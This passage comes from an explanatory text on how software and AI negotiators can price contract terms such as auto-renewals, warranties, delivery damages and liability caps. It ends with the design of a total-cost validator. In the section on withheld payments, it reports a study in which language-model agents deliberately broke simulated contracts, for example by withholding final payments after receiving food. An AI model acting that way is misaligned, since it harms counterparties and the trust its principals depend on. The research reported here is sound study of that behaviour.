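**The minimum** is the present value of the cheapest route out of the contract. For Offer B's plan, that is the $900 due at signature, if the buyer cancels before the first renewal. A three-year initial term, with $900 due at the start of each year, would raise the minimum to

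$900 + $900/1.10 + $900/1.10² = $2,462

If the buyer could leave after one year for a $500 exit fee, the minimum would be $900 + $500/1.10 = $1,355.

**The expected cost** also allows for missed deadlines. Missing the first deadline for Offer B's plan means paying another $900 a year after signature, which is $900/1.10 = $818 in present value. A buyer who missed one deadline could also miss the next. Let *R* be the price of the first renewal, *k* the yearly price increase after that, *r* the interest rate and *q* the chance of missing each deadline. The buyer pays for the first renewal with probability *q*, for the second with probability *q*², and so on. The expected cost of the renewals is

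*qR*/(1 + *r*) + *q*²*R*(1 + *k*)/(1 + *r*)² + … = *qR* / (1 + *r* − *q*(1 + *k*))

The formula on the right holds if *q*(1 + *k*) is less than 1 + *r*. Otherwise the sum grows without limit. The table uses a first renewal at $900 and a 10% interest rate.

| Chance of missing each deadline | Price stays at $900 | Price rises 5% a year | Price rises 10% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $90 | $90 | $91 |
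| 50% | $750 | $783 | $818 |
| 100% | $9,000 | $18,000 | no limit |

These figures assume that missing one deadline doesn't make the next miss more likely, which is optimistic if the company has lost its record of the contract. If there is a 10% chance that the record disappears and nobody ever cancels, the expected cost at a flat price is 10% of $9,000, or $900, which is ten times the figure in the table.

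**The maximum** has no limit in undiscounted dollars when renewals can continue forever, since each year adds another $900. Discounting can make the present value finite. At a 10% discount rate, endless annual payments of $900 starting in a year are worth $9,000 today. But if the contract lets the supplier raise the price by 10% a year or more, the present value has no limit either. A validator that has to guarantee a maximum can't rely on somebody noticing the charge, even though in practice somebody eventually would.

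The option to leave for a fee can reduce the cost of a missed deadline. If the buyer could leave Offer B's plan for $250 and noticed the renewal immediately, it would lose $227 in present value instead of $818.

### Subscription renewals and inattention

The expected cost depends heavily on *q*, and people seem to miss many chances to cancel. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) studied this using transactions on a large American payment card network between August 2017 and December 2021. They compared ordinary months, when a subscription renews by itself, with months when the customer's card was replaced because it had expired or been lost or stolen. After a replacement, the customer usually had to give the seller the new card details to keep the subscription, so doing nothing meant cancelling.

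Einav and colleagues studied ten large services that billed monthly, in categories such as entertainment, home security and newspapers. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions whose payment cards were replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. The share of the original subscribers who remained fell by 2 percentage points in a normal month and by 8 points a month in the two months around a replacement.

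Some customers might have moved the subscription to another card while they waited for the new one. The researchers couldn't link accounts held by the same person, but they checked whether people stopped using the replaced card. Spending on groceries and petrol, which don't involve subscriptions, recovered completely after the replacement, so a general switch to other cards is an unlikely explanation.

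The study used two models to estimate what the missed cancellations are worth to sellers. In the inattention model, a subscriber thinks about the service in any given month with probability *λ*, and cancels if it is then worth less than its price. In the month after a card replacement, *λ* is 1. In other months, the estimates of *λ* averaged 0.18 and ranged from 0.045 to 0.50 across the services. If a service permanently stops being worth its price, a subscriber with *λ* = 0.18 pays for an average of (1 − *λ*)/*λ* = 4.6 unwanted months. At *λ* = 0.045, the average is 21 months.

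In the switching-cost model, subscribers think about the service every month but keep one they don't want because cancelling is too much trouble. After a card replacement, renewing is what takes effort, rather than cancelling.

| Model | Extra revenue, average | Range across services | Reduction in extra revenue from a required choice every six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inattention | 87% | 14% to 230% | 45% |
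| Switching costs | 120% | 17% to 259% | 48% |

The baseline for the extra revenue is a market where everyone is attentive, or where subscriptions end each month by default. For the service with the highest figure in the inattention model, subscribers stayed for an average of 14.2 months, compared with 3.9 months if they had been fully attentive.

The drop at card replacement is strong evidence that many people pay for subscriptions they wouldn't actively renew. The revenue figures depend on more assumptions. The simulations run for ten years, much longer than the 25 months of data, and assume that nobody who cancels returns. In the data, about 20% of those who left for at least two months came back. The models also hold prices and the initial set of subscribers fixed. Einav and colleagues cite a newspaper experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain in which people were less likely to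 sign up if the subscription renewed automatically, so some customers anticipate the problem.

Another simplification has the opposite effect. Some sellers may receive new card details automatically, so their customers don't have to make a choice. When the researchers allowed for this, their estimate of the extra revenue rose.

The sample excludes business payment cards. A company with a contracts department may cancel more reliably than a household, but it may also have hundreds of small renewals that no single employee tracks.

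### Software that never forgets a date

A calendar program can track every notice window, which would seem to set *q* to zero. In the inattention model, sellers earn no extra revenue from a subscriber who always pays attention. But the switching-cost model already assumes that subscribers remember everything, and sellers still earn 120% more.

The card data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. The two models fit almost equally well for half of the services, and the inattention model fits a little better for the other half. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the larger cause, but call their evidence circumstantial. It includes a 2021 survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. So software with a perfect memory would probably prevent many unwanted renewals, though the number can't be estimated from the study.

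Software that can also cancel on the buyer's behalf reduces the effort of cancelling as well as the risk of forgetting, but only if it can use the seller's cancellation procedure. A phone-only rule stopped most of the assistants in Huang and Xiao's rental car simulation. Before signing, an AI negotiator should therefore ask for a cancellation method that the buyer's software can use, such as email to a named address.

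Someone also has to decide whether the service is still worth its price. This is easy for Offer B's plan, because the buyer never wanted it and can schedule the cancellation when signing. For a useful service, the software would need data on how much the company has used it and what a replacement would cost. If the software only sends a reminder to an employee who has left the company, the plan will renew anyway.

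An AI negotiator's work ends when the deal is signed, and it can't act on the notice deadline if nobody starts it again before November. The notice window should therefore go into a contract database or payment system that will still be running then, with a person responsible for it. The negotiator also has to record the right date. If it enters 31 December as the deadline instead of 1 November, a cancellation timed to that date will be too late to stop the renewal.

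Sellers who lose the revenue they earned from customers forgetting to cancel may also change their contracts. A longer initial term or a larger exit fee raises the minimum cost, even for buyers who remember to cancel. *Selling Subscriptions* doesn't test such responses.

### The law on renewals

Several governments are trying to make renewals easier to notice and stop, mainly for consumers. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a "click to cancel" rule in 2024, but an appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required analysis. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026) explains that this revived a 1973 rule that doesn't cover most automatic renewals. The older rule applies to plans in which a seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer declines. The FTC formally restored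 the 1973 text in February 2026, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026), and in March it asked for comments on a possible new rule.

The federal Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act still applies to online sales. According to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026), it requires a seller to disclose the material terms, get the consumer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

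More than 30 states also have renewal laws, according to Mondaq's *FTC's Negative Option Rule Revived* (2026). Section 5-903 of New York's General Obligations Law is unusual in protecting businesses as well as consumers. It covers contracts for the service, maintenance or repair of property that renew for more than a month at a time. The supplier can't enforce the renewal unless it sends the customer a written reminder 15 to 30 days before the deadline for giving notice. A New York buyer might be able to use this law, depending on what Offer B's support plan includes.

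*The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* will give British consumers broader protection. The regulations were still a draft in early December 2026 but are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *PM starts roll out of ‘everyday fixes’ on the cost of living*, a government press release from August 2026, estimates that UK consumers spend £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they don't want.

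Sellers will have to send a reminder about every six months for subscriptions that renew weekly or monthly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New UK Subscription Contracts Regime Ready To Go On 1 January 2027* (2026). They must also send reminders before a free trial turns into a paid plan and before a contract renews for a year or more. After either change, the consumer will have 14 days to cancel. Lewis Silkin's *Unsubscribe From Confusion* (2026) adds that sellers must state the minimum total cost before the customer signs up, and that renewing after 1 January 2027 doesn't by itself bring an older contract under the rules.

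The six-monthly reminder is weaker than the six-monthly choice that Einav and colleagues modelled. A British subscription will continue if the customer ignores the reminder, whereas a subscription in their model ends unless the customer renews it. The 45% reduction in extra revenue therefore cannot be used to predict the effect of the British rules.

The EU's 1993 Unfair Terms Directive lists renewal clauses as potentially unfair if they require consumers to object unreasonably early. The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which does not yet apply, would require sellers to send a reminder between one month and 14 days before renewal for contracts of at least six months, according to Libnanews' *Entrapped subscriptions* (2026). Consumers also wouldn't have to pay after a free trial if the seller hadn't sent a reminder or obtained express consent.

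The British rules cover only sales by businesses to consumers (Legal 500, *U.K.’s Subscription Contract Rules Take Effect On January 1, 2027*, 2026), and the EU measures also protect consumers. A company buying scanners should therefore negotiate its own protection. The safest clause would end the support plan after one year unless the buyer renews it in writing, so a buyer who forgets would pay nothing more. If the supplier insists on automatic renewal, the buyer can ask for a limit of one renewal at $900, which caps the cost of forgetting at $818 in present value.

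## Delivery dates, warranties and other terms that depend on events

A contingent term is one whose cost depends on a later event, such as a late delivery or a broken scanner. Contingent terms include late-delivery damages, warranties, return rights and limits on the seller's liability. The buyer has much less control over these events than over the renewal of Offer B's support plan, which it can stop by cancelling in time.

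### Chance, loss and recovery

Software can price any contingent term in the same way as the risk that a prepaid supplier fails:

expected cost = chance of the event × (loss − amount recovered)

A 10% chance of losing $500 costs the buyer $50 on average. If the contract refunds $300 of the loss, the average cost falls to $20. When several events are possible, the software calculates the average cost of each one and adds the results.

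The amount recovered is what the buyer can expect to collect, which may be less than the contract promises. If the supplier pays only two out of three such claims, the $300 refund counts as $200, and the expected cost rises to $30.

An AI negotiator can find the refund in the contract, but the chance of a late delivery or a breakdown, and the buyer's loss if one happens, have to come from the buyer's own records, such as past deliveries and repair bills. The seller may know the chance better than the buyer but has a reason to understate it.

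### Delivery dates and late-delivery damages

The promised delivery time is two weeks in Offer A and six in Offer B. If the buyer has to rent temporary scanners for $150 a week until the new ones arrive, Offer B's later date costs 4 × $150 = $600, or $3 per scanner.

That calculation doesn't involve probabilities, because the later date is part of the offer. But a supplier may also miss its promised date. Suppose Offer A's supplier has the delivery record below, and the buyer could negotiate damages of $100 per week of delay, up to $400.

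| Arrival | Chance | Buyer's loss | Damages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On time | 70% | $0 | $0 |
| 2 weeks late | 20% | $300 | $200 |
| 6 weeks late | 10% | $900 | $400 |
| Average | | $150 | $80 |

Without damages, the buyer loses an average of $150, so the promise of delivery in two weeks is worth no more than certain delivery in three. Damages reduce the average loss to $70.

A remedy can also make the delay less likely. Suppose the supplier could earn an extra $250 by serving another customer first and delivering these scanners two weeks late. If it owes nothing for lateness, it has good reason to do that. Damages of $100 a week would still leave it $50 better off, while damages of $150 a week would leave it $50 worse off. The $150 rate equals the buyer's weekly loss, so the buyer is fully compensated and the supplier gains from a delay only when the delay earns it more than the buyer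 loses.

Much higher damages may not help, because American and English courts can refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is far out of proportion to the harm, and a supplier that expects to pay damages may raise its price. A buyer without a damages clause may still have a legal claim, but it would have to prove its loss, and few companies would go to court over $300.

As with refunds for broken scanners, the buyer can collect damages most easily while it still owes the supplier money. It would still owe money under Offer A but not under Offer B.

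### Warranty length and exclusions

Offer A's warranty lasts two years and Offer B's lasts 90 days. For the example order, each scanner has a 5% chance of a failure that only the longer warranty covers, and each such failure costs the buyer $100. For the 200 scanners that the buyer needs, the shorter warranty costs

200 × 0.05 × $100 = $1,000

(The failures would happen over the next two years, so discounting at 10% a year would take about $100 off this figure. The example leaves that out.)

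The failure rate is the least certain input. The table shows how the answer changes if it is 2% or 15%, and adds the $600 for later delivery. The last column compares both costs with the $8 saving on Offer B's headline price.

| Failure rate | Cost of the shorter warranty | With the delay | Per scanner | What is left of the $8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $400 | $1,000 | $5 | $3 |
| 5% | $1,000 | $1,600 | $8 | $0 |
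| 15% | $3,000 | $3,600 | $18 | −$10 |

At 5%, the later date and shorter warranty cancel out the whole price difference, even before counting the surplus scanners, handling fee or support plan. At 2%, the lower price would still be worth having, but at 15% it would be a bad bargain.

A range that wide is realistic for a small company. If 3 of its last 60 scanners failed in this way, its best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. The 90-day warranty is weak evidence that these scanners are worse than average, because a seller who expects many failures has more reason to offer a short warranty.

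Exclusions can reduce the value of a long warranty. Suppose 8% of the scanners fail between day 90 and the end of the second year, 3% because somebody dropped them and 5% for other reasons. If Offer A's warranty excludes drops, it covers only the 5% and saves the buyer $1,000. If it also excluded batteries, and batteries caused 2 of those 5 percentage points, it would cover 3% and save $600. The cost of making a claim also reduces the saving. If the buyer paid $12 in postage for each broken scanner, the $1,000 saving would fall to $880.

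The same arithmetic can price a counteroffer. If failures are spread evenly over the 640 days that only the longer warranty covers, extending Offer B's warranty to one year would cover 275 of those days and be worth about $430 to the buyer. The negotiator could therefore accept a price increase of up to $2.15 on each of the 200 scanners in return for the extension.

### Return rights

A right to return the goods is worth the amount by which it reduces the buyer's expected loss. Neither offer in the example order mentions returns, but Offer A's price can be used to illustrate the calculation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the scanners won't work with the buyer's stock software.

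Without a return right, the buyer would have to resell 200 scanners for $40 each, losing $64 on each one and $12,800 in total, for an expected loss of $1,280. If the supplier takes the scanners back for a 15% restocking fee, the buyer loses $15.60 on each one and $3,120 in total, for an expected loss of $312. The return right is therefore worth $968, less any return postage.

A return period is worth nothing if it ends before the buyer can use it. A 14-day return period that starts at signature would expire on the day Offer A's scanners arrive.

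### Liability caps and ruinous losses

The expected cost of a term may not show how bad the worst case is. In the warranty calculation, a 5% failure rate could mean that scanners break independently. About 10 of the 200 would then fail, and the cost would usually be between $400 and $1,600. The same rate could also mean a 5% chance of a design fault that breaks every scanner. The expected cost would still be $1,000, but the buyer would pay either nothing or $20,000.

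A contract's liability cap is the most the seller has to pay if something goes wrong. It matters most for rare, very large losses. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a faulty battery starts a fire that does $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $1,000, the same as in the warranty row. If the contract caps the seller's liability at $24,000, the price of the goods in Offer B, the buyer's expected recovery is only $24.

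A seller with no cap might charge $1,500 more. On average, that is a bad deal for the buyer, because full liability adds only $976 to its expected recovery. A company with $300,000 in assets could still sensibly pay the extra $1,500 (or buy its own insurance, if that costs less), because it wouldn't otherwise survive the fire. The uncapped promise protects the buyer only to the extent that the seller can pay the $1 million.

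AI negotiators can make a company more likely to suffer a rare loss by signing more contracts. If each contract carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of a fire and the risks are independent, a company that signs 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one fire. Software that prices contingent terms should therefore report the largest plausible loss as well as the average, so that an acceptance rule can use both.

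### Penalties in the Supply Chain Management League

For years, programs in the Supply Chain Management League, part of the annual Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), have had to weigh price against timing when they negotiate. *Supply Chain Management League (Standard)* (Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for the more complex of the league's two tracks. Each entrant writes a program to manage a simulated factory, which buys a product from factories earlier in a supply chain, processes it and sells the result to later ones.

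Every offer contains a quantity, a unit price and a delivery day up to ten days ahead. The price must stay within about 10% of the product's trading price, a weighted average of past prices. A factory's profit for the day is

sales − inputs − production − storage cost − shortfall penalty

The factory pays the storage cost for each unit of input left over at the end of the day and the shortfall penalty for each unit it promised but couldn't make. The penalty is a rate multiplied by the trading price of the factory's output. The average rate varies by factory from 0.2 to 1.0.

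To see how this affects a cheap but late contract, suppose a factory owes a customer 10 units today. Its input trades at $10 and its output at $20, production costs $6 a unit, and its penalty rate is 0.6. One supplier offers the inputs today for $11 each, and another offers them tomorrow for $9. The factory can still sell the late units to someone else for $20.

| | Inputs today at $11 | Inputs tomorrow at $9 |
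| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | $200 | $200 |
| Inputs | −$110 | −$90 |
| Production | −$60 | −$60 |
| Shortfall penalty | $0 | −$120 |
| Profit | $30 | −$70 |

The cheaper inputs save $20 and lead to a $120 penalty. Even at the lowest average penalty rate, the penalty would be $40. Apart from rounding, the highest and lowest permitted input prices differ by 20% of the input's trading price. The penalty averages at least 20% of the output's trading price, and the output normally has the higher trading price. So under these rules a discount can rarely make up for a delay that causes a shortfall.

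Early delivery can be costly too. If storage costs 10% of the input's trading price per day, holding a $9 unit for three days costs $3, which is more than the $2 it saves.

The league leaves out the risk that a supplier fails to deliver. A seller that can't produce what it agreed to sell pays a penalty, but the simulator treats the contract as honoured and the buyer still gets the goods. Factories therefore have to consider the delivery date when they value an offer, but not the chance that the supplier will miss it.

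AS0, the program that won this track in 2025, set minimum selling prices from its expected manufacturing and storage costs, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. These minimums are still price limits, but they account for the costs of the other terms. The winners of both tracks relied more on rules tailored to the game than on complex models of their opponents.

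These programs exchange structured offers in which every term has a number. A language model that negotiates in ordinary prose has to identify what could go wrong and then include those events in the contract.

### A catering contract in free text

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested whether language models do this. Its simulation, ContractSim, has a customer and a caterer negotiate in free text for up to 50 rounds and then carry out the contract over 11 weeks. The customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers pizza, pasta and soup in the five even-numbered ones. After signing, neither side can renegotiate or get a refund.

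For scoring, a contract has four formal parts:

- **prices**: one for each dish;
- **delivery schedule**: how many of each dish the caterer delivers in each production week;
- **payment schedule**: how much the customer pays in each payment week;
- **contingency clauses**: which of four supported clauses the contract contains.

The four clauses deal with missed obligations. *Substitution* lets the caterer replace some dishes with others of equal value. *Payment deduction* lets the customer pay less after a shortfall. *Rollover* adds missing dishes to the next delivery. A *grim trigger* lets one side permanently stop performing after the other breaks the contract.

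A contract's satisfiability is the chance that both sides can meet all its obligations if they try. Sajja and Zimmermann use 95% as the standard for a reliable contract.

Some versions of the task have no randomness. In the most random ones, ingredient prices vary, up to half of an order can go missing, and stored ingredients spoil. Only the caterer knows how likely these events are. Making one portion of each of the three dishes takes a total of two units each of mozzarella, basil and tomato. To be certain of receiving two units of an ingredient, the caterer must order and pay for four. Ordering four units of all three ingredients costs $24 at average prices in the first production week, but in the low-value version the customer values the three dishes at only $21. If the caterer orders three units of each, it has only a 30% chance of receiving enough. Leftover ingredients make later weeks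 somewhat cheaper, but there is little room for a deal that is both reliable and profitable.

### Turning the text into terms

ContractSim scores each contract in four steps:

1. Gemini 3.6 Flash extracts the prices, quantities, payments and clauses into a fixed format. Its instructions are to leave a field blank if the contract is silent or ambiguous. If the output is malformed, the model gets up to three attempts.
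2. Ordinary code converts the fields to standard units and marks the contract incomplete if any price, quantity or payment is missing.
3. A separate program checks the totals, the customer's budget, the minimum quantities and whether the caterer's resources are sufficient.
4. A solver calculates the satisfiability and what each side can expect to gain, assuming that each keeps to the contract as long as the other does.

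The models made 1,403 proposals, and the parser extracted complete terms from all of them. The checks found 45 with inconsistent figures and 160 over the customer's budget, including 5 with both faults. The customers accepted 159 contracts. Sajja and Zimmermann compared these with their translations by hand and found no errors.

That record is impressive, but the material was fairly easy. Both agents were prompted to state every price, quantity and payment, and none of the accepted contracts contained a contingency clause beyond those terms. If a contract had included another remedy, such as a cash refund, the parser would have left it out of the score. A buyer's software that did the same could price a contract without accounting for a clause that changes its cost.

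### The 162 negotiations

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol each played both roles in every pairing, three times in each of six versions of the task. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in a contract.

| Result | Accepted contracts |
| --- | --- |
| Both sides could expect to gain or break even | 84.9% |
| At least one side could expect to be worse off than with no deal | 15.1% |
| Satisfiability of at least 95% | 77.4% |
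| Contained a substitution, deduction or rollover clause | 0% |

The bad deals were most common when randomness was high. With high randomness and low dish values, only three of the nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. With high randomness and high dish values, seven did. In the other four versions, all nine did.

The difficulty of the task explains only some of this. Sajja and Zimmermann wrote a simple negotiating program that starts with high demands and gradually lowers them. It has no access to the other side's private information, but when randomness was high it still found mutually beneficial contracts that the language models often missed. Models in both roles also sometimes passed over an offer that was better for them than the one they settled on. This happened in up to 27.8% of agreements for customers and 31.5% for caterers, depending on the model.

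One possible remedy is to add contingency clauses, which can raise the value of a contract without making it less reliable, according to the study's calculations. The models included such clauses when a prompt encouraged them to, but satisfiability hardly improved. A clause also has to fit the rest of the contract. In a separate test on 30 computer-generated contracts that benefited both sides, 9 no longer did after a payment deduction was added and nothing else was changed. A caterer that has to accept deductions may need a higher price or a smaller order in return.

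So a checklist that asks only whether a remedy exists isn't enough. The buyer's software has to recalculate the deal with the remedy included.

### Withheld payments and missed deliveries

Sajja and Zimmermann used 180 computer-generated contracts, instead of the negotiated ones, to study how models carry out a contract. They paired each model with scripted counterparts, including one that keeps to the contract until the model breaks it. The table shows how often each model was the first to break the contract with that counterpart.

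| Model | As customer | As caterer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |

GPT-5.6-Sol typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the food. By then the caterer had no food left to withhold, so a grim trigger couldn't protect it. As a customer, the model ended up with money and food worth $366 on average, compared with $344 for a scripted customer that kept its word.

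The models broke contracts that were easy to satisfy about as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the cause of the breaches. Another language model read the agents' reasoning and classified 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 55.6% of the caterers'. Most of the caterers' other breaches came from poor planning. Sajja and Zimmermann call this analysis preliminary, and it excludes 63 of GPT-5.6-Sol's breaches as a customer because the reasoning behind them wasn't usable.

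The simulated customers were told to maximise their own gain, and they faced no court and no loss of future business. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same counterpart again, cut breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1%, though the models also earned less. These rates give a supplier reason not to assume that the final payment will arrive, but they don't predict how often a real company's AI would refuse to pay, because the company would have its reputation and the courts to consider.

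### What software could catch before signature

Software with the right information could have caught many of the poor ContractSim deals. Four accepted contracts had figures that didn't add up, which a simple program can detect. A caterer's software has the odds of price rises, losses and spoilage, so it could calculate the caterer's expected profit and reject a contract that was likely to lose money or fail. The customer's software doesn't have those odds, but it could still detect that the contract gives the customer no remedy for a missed delivery, and request one.

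It could also check how much the remedy would pay. One of the computer-generated contracts has this schedule, with food priced at $36 in each delivery:

| | Payment due | Total paid | Food delivered so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week 1 | $62 | $62 | $0 |
| Week 3 | $68 | $130 | $36 |
| Week 5 | $12 | $142 | $72 |
| Week 7 | $31 | $173 | $108 |
| Week 9 | $1 | $174 | $144 |
| Week 11 | $6 | $180 | $180 |

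The contract lets the customer deduct for missing food, but only from the next payment, and the customer loses any amount above that payment. If the whole delivery in week 8 failed to arrive, the customer could deduct only $1 for $36 of missing food. A rollover clause would require the caterer to deliver the missing dishes in week 10. But if the caterer stopped delivering after week 7, it would have received $173 for $108 of food, and the customer could hold back only the remaining $7.

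The caterer would also have a reason to stop, because the ingredients for two more deliveries would cost more than the $7 it had left to earn. In one run that Sajja and Zimmermann describe, a caterer played by Claude Opus 5 delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then broke the contract.

A check before signing can calculate how much each side would lose if the other stopped at each date, though it can't establish whether the other side will keep its word. Those losses depend on the payment schedule. If the customer paid $36 after each delivery, the caterer would risk only one delivery and the customer would have prepaid nothing. But this caterer starts with only $40, and ordering enough ingredients to be certain of the first delivery costs $48 at average prices. The customer would therefore have to pay something in advance, and its software could keep that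 advance close to what the first delivery requires.

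## Checking the total cost of a deal

A total-cost validator is a program that computes a deal's total cost from the proposed terms and accepts, rejects or escalates the deal. Escalating a deal means passing it to a person. Like a price cap, the validator runs outside the language model, but it applies its limit to everything the deal costs the principal:

total cost = present value of payments + expected losses − expected recoveries

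The payments include goods, fees and renewals. Late deliveries and breakdowns cause expected losses, and reselling surplus units brings an expected recovery. (The profit check that Liang and Xu recommend works on the same principle but covers only quantity and total payment.)

### How the validator works

Before the negotiation starts, the principal supplies the facts that a contract can't contain, such as how many units it needs, its interest rate and what a week's delay costs it. The validator then takes each proposed deal through these steps:

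1. Read the term sheet, a structured record with one field for each deal term. The validator ignores the conversation.
2. If a field is missing, stop and have the negotiator ask the counterpart.
3. Apply the absolute limits, such as a latest delivery date, a maximum quantity and a ban on open-ended renewals. Reject a deal that breaks one, whatever its price.
4. Convert the remaining terms to money at the date of signature and add them up.
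5. Reject the deal if the total is above the principal's ceiling.
6. Recompute the total on pessimistic inputs, such as a high failure rate and a long delay. Compare this with a worst-case limit, which is the most the principal could bear if things went badly.
7. Accept the deal if the pessimistic total is within the worst-case limit. Otherwise, escalate it.

Step 2 matters because counting a blank as zero rewards sellers for leaving out charges. If Offer B's supplier didn't mention its handling fee, the offer would look $1,500 cheaper. Stops may be frequent at first because sellers often don't state tax or shipping charges until late in a purchase.

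Pactum (2026) announced software that makes some similar checks before negotiation begins. It examines a company's own purchase requests for completeness, verifies contract terms and compares prices with approved lists. The announcement gives no error rates. The software can also correct discrepancies by itself, which would be risky in a finished deal. If a validator changed a 90-day warranty to two years in its own record, the seller would still have agreed to only 90 days.

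In step 4, the software should recompute the whole deal after every change, because terms affect each other. Suppose Offer A's supplier asks to deliver four weeks later. The buyer would spend another $600 on rented scanners, but it would also pay four weeks later, which is worth $155, so the delay would cost $445. A fixed price list that put each week of delay at $150 would overstate this cost.

### Terms that need a limit and terms that need a price

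A limit assigns no cost to delay up to the last permitted day and rules out any later day at any price. A limit on the delivery date makes sense if the buyer has a stocktake in week eight and no other way to do it, but it ignores the $150 that each week before then costs.

A limit caps the loss from a value shift, but it also lets the counterpart worsen a term up to that limit without penalty. If the validator checked only that delivery came within eight weeks, Offer A's supplier could move the date from week two to week eight, costing the buyer $900 without changing the verdict. With an accurate price on each week, the same move adds $900 to the total, so the supplier has to offer something in return or use up room under the ceiling.

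Many terms need both:

| Term | Treatment | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fees and payment dates | price | the contract states amounts and dates |
| Warranty | price | repair records give a failure rate and a cost |
| Delivery date | price, up to a latest date | each week has a known cost until the goods are too late to use |
| Quantity | price, up to a maximum | the buyer can resell a small surplus, but perhaps not a large one |
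| Renewals | limit on their number, then a price | an endless series may have no finite cost |
| Seller's liability | minimum amount | a rare loss could bankrupt the buyer |
| Use of the buyer's data | a person decides | the cost depends on plans that no record contains |

The term in the last row suits neither method. A supplier might ask for the right to use the buyer's sales data, or to "adjust service levels where reasonable". Any dollar figure for such a clause would be a guess, and a ban would block many ordinary contracts, so the validator can only detect the clause and escalate the deal.

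### The full cost of the example order

As first written, Offer B fails at step 3 because its support plan renews indefinitely. Suppose the supplier agrees to limit the plan to one renewal. The table adds up the amounts from the earlier sections and includes that renewal, assuming the buyer misses the deadline to cancel.

| Term | Offer A | Offer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goods | $20,552 | $24,000 |
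| Resale of 50 surplus scanners | | −$2,000 |
| Handling | | $1,500 |
| Support plan, first year | | $900 |
| Support plan, one renewal | | $818 |
| Delivery four weeks later | | $600 |
| Shorter warranty | | $1,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$20,552** | **$26,818** |
| Per needed scanner | $102.76 | $134.09 |
| $100 cap on the headline price | rejected | accepted |
| $22,000 ceiling on total cost | accepted | rejected |

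Offer B has the lower headline price but costs about 30% more in total than Offer A. A ceiling on total cost of at least $20,552 but less than $26,818 would allow Offer A and rule out Offer B, the reverse of what the price cap does.

The buyer should base its ceiling for total cost on what the scanners are worth to it or what the next-best alternative would cost. The ceiling has to leave room for costs that the old price cap didn't cover. Multiplying that cap by the quantity would give $20,000, which would rule out both offers.

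The delivery and warranty rows count only the difference between the offers, which is enough to rank them, but a ceiling applies to the whole cost. Under either offer, the buyer also rents scanners for the first two weeks for $300, which brings the cost of Offer A to $20,852. If its supplier delivered six weeks late, the extra rental would add $900, for a total of $21,752, less the interest saved by paying later. Offer A would stay under a worst-case limit of, say, $23,000.

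### Which assumptions carry the result

The gap between the offers is $6,266, and most of it doesn't depend on any forecast. The buyer owes $26,400 under Offer B and $20,800 under Offer A, a difference of $5,600. Offer A's later payment date adds $248 to the gap. The remaining rows of Offer B (resale, renewal, delay and warranty) partly cancel out and add $418.

| Changed assumption | Offer B's total | More than Offer A |
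| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $26,818 | $6,266 |
| Surplus scanners can't be sold | $28,818 | $8,266 |
| Surplus scanners fetch $80 each | $24,818 | $4,266 |
| Buyer cancels the plan on time | $26,000 | $5,448 |
| Later delivery costs nothing | $26,218 | $5,666 |
| Failure rate is 2% | $26,218 | $5,666 |
| Failure rate is 15% | $28,818 | $8,266 |
| Plan is worth $900 a year to the buyer | $25,100 | $4,548 |
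| $80 resale, cancellation on time, free delay and 2% failures together | $22,800 | $2,248 |

The most important assumption is that the buyer needs 200 scanners. If it needed 250, they would cost $25,690 at Offer A's price. Offer B would then be $190 cheaper, at $25,500, if the buyer also wanted the support plan for a year, cancelled it on time, could wait four weeks at no cost and lost nothing from the shorter warranty.

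The negotiator can also use this breakdown to decide what to bargain over. Without the minimum quantity and support plan, Offer B would cost $19,200 for 200 scanners, $1,200 for handling at $6 each, $600 for the later delivery and $1,000 for the shorter warranty. The total would be $22,000, which is exactly the ceiling, so the offer would pass. Reporting the ceiling to an AI negotiator is risky, because the negotiator might reveal it. A supplier on Offer A's terms that knew the ceiling could raise its price from $104 to $111 per scanner and still pass.

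### Annual percentage rates

Lenders and governments have used single-number measures of cost for decades, and each has gaps that a validator could reproduce.

Under the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, American lenders must disclose an annual percentage rate (APR). This is the yearly interest rate at which the present value of the borrower's payments equals the amount borrowed less certain upfront charges. Suppose a borrower takes a five-year, $1,000 loan at 8%, pays a $30 fee at the start and repays the $1,000 at the end. The borrower receives $970 after the fee, so the APR is 8.8%. The loan is cheaper than one at 9.5% with no fee.

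If the borrower repays the loan after one year, however, the cost is $110 on $970, or 11.3%, and the 9.5% loan would have been cheaper. Lenders calculate the APR for the scheduled term, so it can mislead anyone who expects to repay early. The APR also excludes some charges, such as late-payment fees and, on home loans, reasonable fees for appraisals and title checks. A lender can raise these charges without raising its APR, much as a seller can raise a handling fee without breaching a price cap.

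### Life-cycle costing

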